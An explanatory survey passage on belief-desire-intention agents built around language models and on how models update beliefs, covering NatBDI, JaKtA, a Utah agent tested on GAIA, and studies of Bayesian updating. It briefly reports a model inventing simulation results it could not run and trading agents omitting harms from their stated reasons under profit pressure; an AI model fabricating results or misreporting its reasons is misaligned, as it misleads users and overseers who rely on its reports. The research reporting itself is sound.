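The models almost never produced a working plan without help from the programmer, but with the fullest prompt and the lowest temperature, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 succeeded every time. So the programmer's job changes from writing plans to explaining what the agent's vocabulary means. For this task, explaining took more text than writing the plans would have, since the expert's three plans come to about 100 tokens, a tenth of the prompt. The explanations are worth writing only if the agent can use them for many goals, and the experiments tested just one.

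An older result that Battistini cites suggests why the explanations matter so much. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of a set of block-stacking problems, but only 4.3% when arbitrary words replaced the names of the objects and actions. The problems were logically identical, so the model had relied heavily on familiar names. The models in both experiments are far less capable than those of late 2026, which may need much less explanation, but a newer model still can't determine what a programmer meant by an ambiguous name.

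Reaching home was also a lenient standard. On a grid with 25 cells, successful runs took an average of 33 steps with the expert's plans, 38 with DeepSeek's and 1,033 with GPT-4.1's. DeepSeek's plans were quick, but they almost never used variables. A robot with a plan for `reach(home)` would need another call to the model, with another chance of error, before it could reach a rock.

The judge's scores also did not show which plans worked. In Battistini's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received the highest average score for resemblance to the expert's plans but had the lowest success rate. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have favoured its own style. Running a plan on a few test cases would be a better check than asking a model to rate it.

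### Errors the interpreter can and cannot catch

NatBDI's typical error is a false entailment, where the model accepts a condition that the beliefs don't support. Textual entailment is looser than logic because it depends on what a reader would reasonably infer. In an example from Ichida and colleagues, several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow. Most readers would infer that some companies in the poll reported higher costs, although the airlines might not have reported them. This looseness does little harm when the agent is deciding whether to open a cupboard. But if the hotel assistant inferred "the Astoria has a free room" from "the Astoria usually has rooms on weekdays", it could tell the user to expect a room that isn't available.

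Models can also judge entailment by how many words two sentences share. This can produce errors with pairs such as "The Astoria has a free room" and "the Astoria has no free room", which differ by one word but mean opposite things. The interpreter receives only a yes or a no, so it can't detect the mistake and runs the wrong plan.

The opposite error, a missed entailment, makes the agent overlook a plan that applies. A classical agent would then fail and could report the failure. NatBDI instead lets the fallback policy act, which is reasonable in a game but dangerous when the agent is an assistant that can make purchases with a credit card.

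In JaKtA, an invented action is fairly easy to catch. If a model writes `execute teleport(home)` despite the prompt and the plan gets into the library, the interpreter reports an unknown action when it reaches that step and removes the plan. But by then the agent has already carried out the earlier steps. If a plan cancelled the user's old room and then called a nonexistent action to book a new one, the user would have nowhere to stay. Code could prevent this by checking every action in a new plan against the list of known actions before adding the plan to the library.

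A plan can be well formed, use only known actions and still be bad. One of DeepSeek's answers in Battistini's thesis includes a plan for when the robot is already home, whose only step is `stop()`. According to the prompt, this action stops the agent. That did no damage because the robot's sole goal was to get home, but a similar plan would shut down a hotel assistant after its first booking, with other users' requests still waiting. The answer also introduces a goal of exploring and a belief about visited places that none of its plans use. The parser doesn't reject any of this, and tracking the steps doesn't expose the bad plan, because `stop()` does what it is meant to do.

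To catch such a plan, the interpreter would need a test for what should be true after the plan runs. A programmer could supply one, such as checking for `there_is(home, here)` for the robot or a database record for a booking. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) takes a stricter approach and derives plans from a formal logic, which gives them a logical guarantee.

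### How much of the interpreter is left

Both systems keep most of the 1990s control cycle. The table shows where a model or learned policy has replaced code.

| Stage | NatBDI | JaKtA with plan generation |
|---|---|---|
| Store beliefs | Code, as sentences | Code, as logical facts |
| Find plans for a goal | Code | Code |
| Check their conditions | Entailment model | Code |
| Supply a missing plan | Learned policy, one action at a time | Language model |
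| Keep track of subgoals and run steps | Code | Code |

In both NatBDI and JaKtA, a person can still read the agent's beliefs and see which plan it chose. Ichida's doctoral thesis, *A BDI-based architecture for autonomous agents in textual environments* (2025), gives this transparency as one of the main aims of the approach. NatBDI's record can include the sentences that the model compared, but not why the model classified one as following from the other. JaKtA's conditions remain ordinary logic, so a programmer can trace exactly why a generated plan ran. The plan may still be poor, but a programmer can examine it before the agent uses it.

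JaKtA also stores generated plans and reuses them whenever the same goal comes up, unless a step fails. Later runs therefore need no model call and behave predictably. But JaKtA will keep reusing a plan that works badly without failing, whereas a bad step in a plain tool loop affects only one run. Battistini's code also doesn't limit how many plans the library can accumulate.

The extension also drops one of Jason's safeguards, the source labels on beliefs. Battistini explains that JaKtA agents with plan generation ignore these labels when they check conditions. The model doesn't write them, because asking it to would complicate the prompt. This makes no difference for a robot alone on a grid, but with the hotel assistant, a claim on a hotel's web page can satisfy a condition as easily as the user's own words.

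A designer could restore the labels and stop generated plans from calling risky actions directly. The prompt would offer the goal `room_booked` but not the action `reserve`, and code would reject any generated plan that contained `reserve`. A generated plan could then book a room only through the handwritten booking plan, so all of that plan's checks would apply.

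## A whole cycle built from language-model calls: the Utah agent

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a University of Utah agent that uses a language model at nearly every stage of its control cycle. In NatBDI and JaKtA, a BDI interpreter ran the cycle and called a model at one stage. In the Utah agent, the model reads the request, forms beliefs and an intention, writes the plan, carries out the steps and later edits the plan library. Ordinary code passes results from one stage to the next and checks some of them. The researchers hope this structure will stop errors from compounding over long tasks.

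Here, "self-aware" means only that the prompts describe how the program will use the model's output. For example, the prompt for stating a goal specifies that code will test whether the agent has reached the goal, and calls for a condition that code can check.

### Seven phases

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | User's message | Beliefs and a desire | Model |
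| Formalise | Desire and beliefs | An intention with a test for success | Model |
| Deliberate | Intention, beliefs and plan library | A stored plan or a new one | Model |
| Execute | Plan and a copy of the beliefs | New beliefs | Harness orders the steps; model carries them out |
| Verify | A step's result and its postcondition | Pass or fail | Usually harness |
| Satisfy | Beliefs and the test for success | An answer or another attempt | Usually harness |
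| Review | Records of recent intentions and plans | Plans kept, refined or removed | Model |

The agent perceives and formalises once for each message. It then repeats the next four phases until it has an answer or reaches a limit on attempts. By default, it reviews its plans after every three completed intentions.

The 1995 interpreter collected new events on every pass, but the published Utah algorithm does not read new messages during a task. A hotel assistant built this way could finish booking a room in the centre before it read that the user would rather be near the airport. The algorithm also lacks the 1995 interpreter's call for dropping impossible goals. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the agent is close to blindly committed, with a limit on how long it tries.

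It would be risky to rely on the model to notice that a goal is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models planning tasks, some of which had no solution. The models recognised the unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts.

Nowaczyk argues that a model may propose beliefs and plans, but that explicit rules in the surrounding program must govern which ones the agent adopts and when it revises them. The Utah agent only partly meets this requirement. Code determines when a step can run and usually whether it passed, but the model determines what the agent believes and writes the tests that the code applies.

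### From a question about the Moon to an intention

Lawton and colleagues illustrate the phases with a question from GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. The question is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance between the Earth and the Moon at its closest, if he could keep up his record pace forever. The solver must take this distance, the Moon's minimum perigee, from Wikipedia and round to the nearest 1,000 hours, according to the full wording reprinted in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025). The expected answer is 17.

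In the perceive phase, the model produces two kinds of belief. *Schema beliefs* are abstract and describe the type of problem. Here they record that the task involves a ratio, a value from a specified outside source, and rounding to the nearest 1,000. *Ground beliefs* are concrete and have names, values and units:

```
target_entity = earth_moon_distance     km      source: user
target_entity = eliud_kipchoge_speed    km/h    source: user
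rounding_unit = 1000                    hours   source: user
```

The first two contain only the quantities that the agent has to find, with no numbers yet. They also share a name. When the harness stores beliefs from later steps, a new value replaces any old one with the same name. If it did the same with these two, the speed would overwrite the distance.

The model also writes a desire, which is a sentence about working out how long the run would take. In the formalise phase, it turns the desire into a typed intention, meaning one with a fixed set of fields and a label for the kind of task. With some fields put in plainer words, the intention is:

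```
type:                  compute_ratio_retrieval_rounding
goal:                  work out how long the run would take
still to find:         the distance, the pace and the rounded time
done when:             ground_belief(final_answer) is known
```

The last field, which Lawton and colleagues call the satisfaction condition, is the test for success. Code can check it without a model call by looking for a belief named `final_answer`, whereas a model would have to judge a condition such as "the task is complete". As a shortcut, if any step's output contains "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a value, the harness takes that value and stops. The form of the model's text can end a task this way, as in the plain loop.

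### A plan meant for other questions

In the deliberate phase, the harness puts the intention, the beliefs and the entire plan library into one prompt and asks the model for a matching plan. This limits how far the library can grow, because every stored plan lengthens the prompt. If nothing matches, the model writes a new plan. For the Moon question it wrote five steps:

| Step | Waits for | Work | Postcondition |
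|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Nothing | Look up Kipchoge's pace in km/h | `denominator` is known |
| S2 | Nothing | Look up the Moon's minimum perigee | `numerator` is known |
| S3 | S1 and S2 | Divide the distance by the pace | `raw_result` is known |
| S4 | S3 | Round to the nearest 1,000 hours | `rounded_result` is known |
| S5 | S4 | Give the final answer | `final_answer` is known |

The steps form a directed acyclic graph, which means each step lists the steps it depends on and the dependencies never form a loop. S1 and S2 can run at the same time.

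The belief names describe roles, such as `numerator`, so that the agent can reuse the plan. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a question about a snail crossing the Sahara. It also requires dividing a distance by a speed, so a plan for one question should fit the other. NatBDI, by contrast, needed a person to write its plans.

In the printed plan, however, only the belief names are general. In S1 the agent still looks up Kipchoge's pace, and in S2 the distance to the Moon. A person or another model call would have to rewrite both steps before the plan could work for the snail.

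The plan also contains a mistake. Wikipedia gives the minimum perigee as 356,400 km, which takes about 17,053 hours at 20.9 km/h. S4 rounds this to 17,000, but the question asks for thousands of hours, and no step divides by 1,000. An agent that followed the plan exactly would answer 17,000 instead of 17.

### Three levels of checking

Each step runs its own small tool loop, in which the model can search the web, run shell commands and read files. In the published example, step S1 produces the belief `denominator = 20.9 km/h` and a flag marking its postcondition as met. The harness doesn't rely on the flag and checks the postcondition separately, using the first of three methods that applies.

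| Method | How it works | Postcondition it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | Code looks for a belief with a given name | `denominator` is known |
| Prolog query | Model translates the postcondition and beliefs into a logic program; a Prolog interpreter runs it | The pace is between 15 and 25 km/h |
| Model judgement | Model reads the beliefs and answers true or false | The pace comes from a reliable source |

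The last two postconditions are invented examples. Prolog is a programming language that derives answers from facts and rules. Its interpreter applies the rules exactly, but the model can still mistranslate the postcondition into Prolog. The agent rarely uses Prolog, because about 90% of postconditions use the pattern match, which the prompts encourage. When the harness does try Prolog, the model often writes a program that the interpreter cannot evaluate.

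If a check fails, the harness records the type of failure and returns to the deliberate phase. The agent keeps the beliefs it has gathered, so the next plan can use them.

### Why a name check cannot detect a false belief

The pattern match applies this rule, where *n* is a name and *v* is a value:

`n is known  ⇔  the store contains (n, v) for some v`

The checks in the five-step plan test only whether a value exists. In one run without stored plans, the agent began the Moon question by searching for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace. Its final answer was 0.0003561723 hours, or about 1.3 seconds. That is how long light takes to travel 384,400 km, the Moon's average distance, so the agent apparently used the wrong distance as well. The checks would have accepted all of this because the run produced a denominator, a numerator and a final answer.

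A range check on the pace would have rejected the speed of light but missed the wrong distance, since 384,400 km at Kipchoge's pace takes about 18,400 hours, which rounds to a plausible 18 thousand. To detect that error, the harness would have to compare the distance with the Wikipedia page. The belief's source field would not help it find the page, because in the published example the field contains only `web_search`. Lawton and colleagues plan to add fuller provenance later.

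Keeping beliefs after a failure creates another gap. Suppose an abandoned plan left a wrong `denominator` in the store. If the next plan's first step should find the denominator but finds nothing, the name check can still pass because of the old value.

The check can also reject a correct result. If S1 finds the right pace but saves it as `marathon_pace`, the harness finds no `denominator` and fails the step.

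### Results on 53 questions

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 53 level-1 GAIA questions whose answers are public. Level 1 is the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and people score about 95% on it.

| Run | Plans at the start | Attempts per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0 | 1 | 5 (9.4%) |
| Single pass, stored plans | 52 | 1 | 5 (9.4%) |
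| Simulation | 0 | Up to 3 | 7 (13.2%) |

In the simulation, the program checked each answer against the correct one, and a model revised the plan after a wrong answer. An assistant doing real work has no answer key, so it can't use this check to decide when to try again. The agent got six questions right in the first round, one more in the second and none in the third. The 13.2% score counts a question as correct if any attempt succeeded, so it is not comparable with the other scores.

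The simulation's first round also started without plans and got six questions right, while the single pass got five. A difference of one question can therefore easily arise by chance. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of five runs from about 4% to 20%.

The 52 stored plans came from the simulation, which used the same 53 questions. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the plans didn't raise the score because they overlapped too little with the types of question. So little overlap is surprising if the agent had already worked on every question. The model may have failed to match questions with the right plans, or the plans may have been poor.

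The researchers do see a benefit in the agent's reasoning. With a stored plan, it looked up the correct pace and distance for the Moon question and answered 16.95. The benchmark marked this wrong because the expected answer was 17, but it is far better than 1.3 seconds. However, this is a single example, and the plan came from a run that had included the same question.

The paper lists six types of failure without counting them:

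- **Bad retrieval**, the most common: a search returned wrong or irrelevant information, or nothing, and later steps used the result.
- **Ignored files**: the agent searched the web for information that was in a file supplied with the question.
- **Wrong computation**: the agent used the wrong formula, or a shell command dropped the decimals.
- **Missing belief**: a step reported success, but the harness found no belief with the expected name.
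- **Deadlock**: a step saved a belief under an unexpected name, so the remaining steps waited for something that never arrived.
- **Wrong format**: the answer was nearly right, such as 16.95 instead of 17.

A plain loop could make most of these mistakes too, but the missing beliefs and the deadlocks come from the added structure. In a plain loop, the sentence "Kipchoge's pace is 20.9 km/h" would stay in the transcript, and the next call could use it no matter what it had been named.

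### No plain loop for comparison

Lawton and colleagues' test program can run different agents on the same questions, but they report no results for a plain tool loop with Qwen3-8B. Without that comparison, their scores don't show whether the BDI structure helps. They also caution against treating the scores as a measure of BDI's value, because poor searches and tool choices limited the agent so much.

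In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen3-8B with ReAct scored 35.9% on level-1 questions, which is higher than the Utah agent's score. The set appears to be a text-only selection that, according to *ReThinker* (2026), has 39 level-1 questions. Leaving out questions with files cannot by itself explain the gap, because the Utah agent would score only 12.8% even if all five of its correct answers in a single pass were among those 39. But the ReAct agent also had a better browsing tool, and a model graded its answers, perhaps more leniently than an exact match would. The Utah agent's structure may have lowered its score, but a fair test would need the same tools and grading.

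Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, came closer to such a test. Starace ran five stronger models on the same number of level-1 questions, three times each, with three designs. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The third had separate prompts for a planner, an actor and a rater that checked the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface.

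| Model | ReAct | Plan, then execute | Planner, actor, rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 23.4 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 84.3 |

Planning first halved the score of the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7. But on the harder level-2 questions, Opus rose from 56% with ReAct to 82% when it planned first. The ReAct agent had a different web tool and no text editor, so comparisons with it reflect differences in tools as well as structure. The two planning designs had identical tools, yet Haiku's scores with them differed by 25 percentage points.

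Level 1 may also be a poor test of planning, because its questions take fewer than five steps. *KAIJU* (2026) compared ReAct with an agent that, like the Utah one, plans a graph of steps. The graph agent got nine of 42 level-1 questions right and ReAct got eight. On the 19 hardest questions, the graph agent got four right and ReAct got none. This fits the idea that structure matters more on long tasks, although a difference of four questions is weak evidence.

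Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues got less encouraging results from 1,800 planning attempts. Code checked every action against a formal model of the task that the agents couldn't see. Success varied more between language models than between agent designs, and neither a critic nor a memory of past failures improved on ReAct.

### Belief, desire and intention as prompt labels

Some simulations of people use BDI terms much more loosely. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, simulate older adults in China who decide whether to cooperate with their neighbours and whether to adopt a digital care service. When an agent receives a proposal, the prompt lists three things to consider: how reliable the partner is ("Belief"), whether the agent cares most about trust, benefit or avoiding risk ("Desire"), and what to decide ("Intention"). The model then answers "accept" or "reject"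 with a short reason, all in one call.

The prompt doesn't ask the model to return a belief or a desire for code to store. Other parts of the program do keep information between rounds, including trust scores and a history of interactions. Accepting a proposal doesn't commit the agent, because a second prompt reminds the model that it accepted and asks whether it will keep its word. This makes sense in a study of broken promises, but in Bratman's account an intention would normally settle the question.

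Ling and colleagues report that cooperation fell by 71.6% when they removed the BDI module. They describe that module as the core of the agents' decision-making, so the result doesn't show that the three labels matter. A better test would keep the questions and replace the labels with "first", "next" and "last", which would probably change the agents' behavior very little.

The same test is useful for other systems. In *Who and Where Am I?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid's "belief" is a map of the objects it has seen, which code updates as it moves. A model generates its desires and intentions as text. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents choose memes to post for profit and fill in belief, desire and intention fields for each choice. The paper compares what the agents report in these fields with what they do.

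| System | Rename the labels everywhere | Remove what they label |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated older adults | Probably little change | The model loses some guidance but can still answer |
| Humanoid | Probably little change | The agent no longer knows where objects are |
| Meme traders | Probably little change | The researchers lose their record of stated reasons |
| Utah agent | Probably little change | Steps cannot share results, and the name checks fail |

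The meme traders also show that a field called "belief" may omit things the model would recognise as true. Sakib and colleagues showed models 92 memes in isolation, and the models labelled 88% of them harmful. Agents that had to earn enough to stay in the market mentioned harm for only 53% of the same memes. The researchers therefore treat the fields as reports that the prompt elicits, not as evidence of what the model internally recognises.

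In the Utah agent, code reads the beliefs and acts on them, so their names matter in a way that the simulated adults' labels don't. Renaming `ground_belief` to `fact` throughout the code and prompts would have little effect, but renaming it only in the prompts would make the pattern matches fail. The model causes a smaller version of this problem whenever it saves a pace as `marathon_pace` and a later step waits for `denominator`.

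## Do models update beliefs correctly and act on them?

The Utah agent's name checks pass as soon as a belief has a value, even a doubtful one. An agent could instead record how probable each belief is and revise that probability as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the exact revision, so researchers can compare a model's beliefs with the ones it should have reached. Their results seem to conflict. In some tests models drift further towards their first opinion, in others they overreact to new data, and in one they match the ideal answer to three decimal places. The tests differ in whether the model could reason before answering, which tools it had, and whether it knew how reliable the evidence was, and these differences explain much of the conflict.

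### Bayes' rule and a hotel listing

Suppose the hotel assistant starts with an 80% probability, its *prior*, that the Astoria has a free room. It then finds the Astoria marked as full on a listing site. Because the site is often out of date, it marks only 90% of full hotels as full, and also marks 10% of hotels that still have rooms as full. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these two rates, called *likelihoods*, to give the new probability, or *posterior*. The vertical bar means "given".

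```
P(free | "full") = P("full" | free) × P(free) / P("full")
                 = 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2)
                 = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31
```

The same calculation is easier in odds. The assistant starts at 4 to 1 in favour of a room. A "full" mark is nine times as common at full hotels as at hotels with rooms, so the odds become 4 to 9, or about a 31% chance of a room. If a second site has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, its "full" mark changes the odds to 4 to 81, or about 5%. But if the second site copies the first, the assistant has learned nothing and should stay at 31%. The assistant has to know where each report came from to apply the rule correctly.

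Bayes' rule assumes that the agent's beliefs form a consistent set of probabilities. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to the Astoria having a room and 0.5 to its being full, and treats these as fair prices for bets. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one euro if there is a room, and 50 cents for a ticket worth one euro if there isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the assistant spends 1.10 euros to receive 1 euro. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, use the same two numbers and point out that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated beliefs break an axiom of probability. A hotel assistant places no bets, but inconsistent beliefs could lead it to turn down another hotel because the Astoria probably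 has a room and then warn the user that the Astoria is probably full.

The rule also limits what an agent can expect of its own future beliefs. Before it opens the listing site, the assistant can work out where each result would take it:

| Listing | Chance of seeing it | New belief in a free room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Full" | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.49 |
| "Available" | 0.74 | 0.97 | +0.17 |

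Weighted by their probabilities, the two new beliefs average exactly 0.80, which is the assistant's current belief. This is the *Martingale property*. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that expected its estimate to rise should already have raised it. Here a rise is much more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger, so the agent can't expect a net change either way. Researchers are therefore slightly imprecise when they say, as they often do, that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its next update.

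### Consistent within a conversation, less so between them

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. They tested three rules of probability with ten scenarios each. The table shows some of the answers Gemini 2.5 Pro gave when asked each question in a separate conversation.

| Rule | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 50%, 55% |
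| A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one | Will Nvidia's share price close below $150 on any day in 2026? Below $140? | 80%, 90% |
| Rewording changes nothing | Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? Will its death toll reach four figures? | 3%, 10% |

When the questions came in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they came in the same conversation, violations fell to one in 10 scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model.

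The test is strict: any difference, however small, counts as a violation. A few of its pairs are also inexact. In one, the questions are whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive and whether he will still hold the job, which leaves out the possibility that he resigns. Such flaws raise the counts in both conditions, so they don't explain the large gap between them.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that models have learned the rules but have no record shared across conversations to apply them to. A belief base is such a record. If a harness needs the probability that the Astoria is free and the probability that it isn't, it can ask the model for the first, store it, and have code compute the second as `1 − P(free)`.

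### Entrenchment without evidence, overreaction with it

*Belief entrenchment* is a systematic tendency to update in favour of what one already thinks, regardless of the evidence. It is hard to detect in a single case, because someone who grows more confident may have found a good argument. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for it across many cases. They take the belief a model expresses at the start of its reasoning and fit a straight line that predicts the later change:

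`change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error`

The slope *M*, called the Martingale Score, should average zero for a rational agent. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average gain 0.05 more in each step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.3.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed in it. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly lowered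 the average score, which was 0.072 across all the tests, compared with 0.075 with no special prompt.

A positive score could mean either that the first belief was too cautious or that the last one was too extreme. In forecasting, where the outcomes are known, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, which suggests that the last belief was too extreme. At a score of about 0.04, forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for papers. They studied how models' reasoning changed their beliefs, but did not test how models responded to evidence they had looked up.

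Akke and colleagues did test how models respond to new evidence, and found the opposite fault. All five models they tested changed their beliefs more than a rational agent would have, on every dataset where the researchers could measure it. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched seven datasets for the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction. In each round they proposed a batch of experiments and received the results.

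They also corrected a flaw in the Martingale Score. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.6 but the first reading happens to be 0.7. The next reading will probably be lower, so the belief appears to have fallen. Over many readings, this noise produces a negative score, which indicates overreaction, even for a perfectly rational agent. Akke and colleagues still found overreaction after removing this effect. The same noise would have lowered He and colleagues' scores, so it can't explain their positive results.

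The two findings are consistent if models grow more confident in their existing beliefs when they have only their own arguments to go on, but overreact to new data. A hotel assistant with both faults might become more confident in its first choice during a long comparison, then abandon it over one bad review.

A model's own output can shift its beliefs even when that output contains no argument. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A rational agent's probabilities would not have drifted, because there was no new information. In a plain tool loop, a model may similarly treat its own earlier statements as evidence.

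### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

To judge an update in a forecast, researchers have to guess how strong the evidence was. Filbry and colleagues avoided this by building two tasks where they could compute the correct posterior and compare the model's answer with it.

The first task is Twenty Questions, played with 40 animals. After each answer, the model rates how well every animal on its list fits all the answers so far. The ideal updater multiplies together the model's own judgements about single questions, such as how likely an otter is to get a "yes" to "Does it swim?" The comparison therefore tests whether the model's overall belief agrees with its separate judgements, not how much it knows about animals. Unlike in strict Bayesian updating, the model may add animals to its list during the game.

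The second task, ProteinWorld, has right answers that don't depend on the model being tested. Its proteins and their properties are invented, so no model can have learned about them in training. Each of the five worlds has eight proteins and six experiments. The model receives the prior, the exact probability distribution of every property and the results so far, and must give the probability of each protein. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one property, and a formula gives the posterior. In the hard version, the properties depend on one another and the experiments return noisy mixtures of them. No formula gives the posterior in this version, so the ideal updater estimates it from 30,000 random samples per protein.

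In a small example of the simple version, four proteins start out equally likely, and an experiment measures a Helix-Torsion Index of −1.47. The likelihood column shows how likely that result is for each protein.

| Protein | Likelihood | Correct posterior | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | Gemma 4 31B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
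| The other two | Almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Since the priors are equal, the correct posterior for Xylocorein is its likelihood, 0.354, divided by the sum of the likelihoods. Without reasoning, Gemma ranked the proteins correctly but gave Nebulase ten times the correct probability.

The researchers score the difference over all hypotheses θ (theta) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

`KL = Σ ideal(θ) × log( ideal(θ) / model(θ) )`

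The first score is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows very large when the model almost rules out a hypothesis the ideal updater still considers possible, which is a serious error because later evidence is unlikely to revive that hypothesis. A second score compares the probability the model gives to the true answer with the probability given by an ideal agent that also chooses its own questions or experiments.

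Five open models answered without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 35B. All diverged from the ideal updater on both tasks after a few results. By the end, each gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal updater did. The weakest models hardly ever identified the animal.

The three newer models could also reason before answering. When they did, their divergence on the simple version of ProteinWorld fell close to zero no matter how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal agent. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. The remaining errors on ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of room to reason. Models also tended to recheck a correct answer for thousands of tokens, though a few lines of code could do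 the calculation.

Reasoning was not enough for the hard version. The next table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded about four proteins after two experiments.

| Protein | Ideal updater | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
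| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini recognised that no formula would work and that it should simulate the experiments with random samples. It couldn't run a simulation, so it described one and invented the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from average values and gave two possibilities that remained open a probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and came very close to the ideal answer. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and made a rough approximation instead of inventing results.

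Filbry and colleagues also asked whether a strict harness still helps. BED-LLM, a harness for Twenty Questions, asks the model only how likely each animal is to get a "yes" to each question, and code works out the rest. The three reasoning models guessed the animal about as well with a single prompt describing the procedure as they did with the harness. The researchers conclude that harnesses can now leave more of the updating to the model, but they would keep an explicit record of beliefs so that people can inspect it and separate conversations stay consistent. They compared only how well the models guessed, so the result doesn't establish that the underlying beliefs were equally good.

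### Reading beliefs from a network's activations

Filbry and colleagues had reasoning models write down a probability. A model that only acts may contain information that it never puts into words. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such information in three games.

| Game | How it works | What the player has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | Two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs | How often the opponent plays A |
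| Generalized Kuhn Poker | Three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet over three rounds | The other players' cards |
| The Chameleon | Everyone but one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue | The chameleon's identity or, for the chameleon, the word |

As a language model processes text, the layers of its network produce lists of numbers called *activations*. Sobotka and colleagues recorded these just before the model chose its move. They trained *linear probes*, formulas that take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the hidden fact. They also asked the model directly what it thought the fact was. Most tests used the open models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

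The probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train a standard probe and used a cruder method.

A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To test this, the researchers trained an equally simple formula on the raw facts of the game. It did almost as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent played A, which requires little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating alone. The probes did much better than chance at finding the equilibrium, so the network must have done part of the computation.

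Sobotka and colleagues call what a probe finds an "internal belief", though their definition doesn't require the model to use it. A BDI agent's beliefs must inform its choices, so a probe can find only a possible belief, and we have to look at the model's actions to tell whether it is one.

The decoded beliefs were also fragile. When the opponent followed one of two strategies described in the prompt, probes on the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each strategy also varied with the colour of the round, accuracy fell below 65%.

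The researchers compared each belief update during play with the one Bayes' rule requires. In the hotel example, every independent "full" mark should divide the odds of a free room by nine, whether it is the first or the fifth. Updates to the models' decoded beliefs started close to this standard, but their correlation with the correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. In the matrix games, Llama's later updates mostly went in the right direction but were too small.

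### From a belief to a choice

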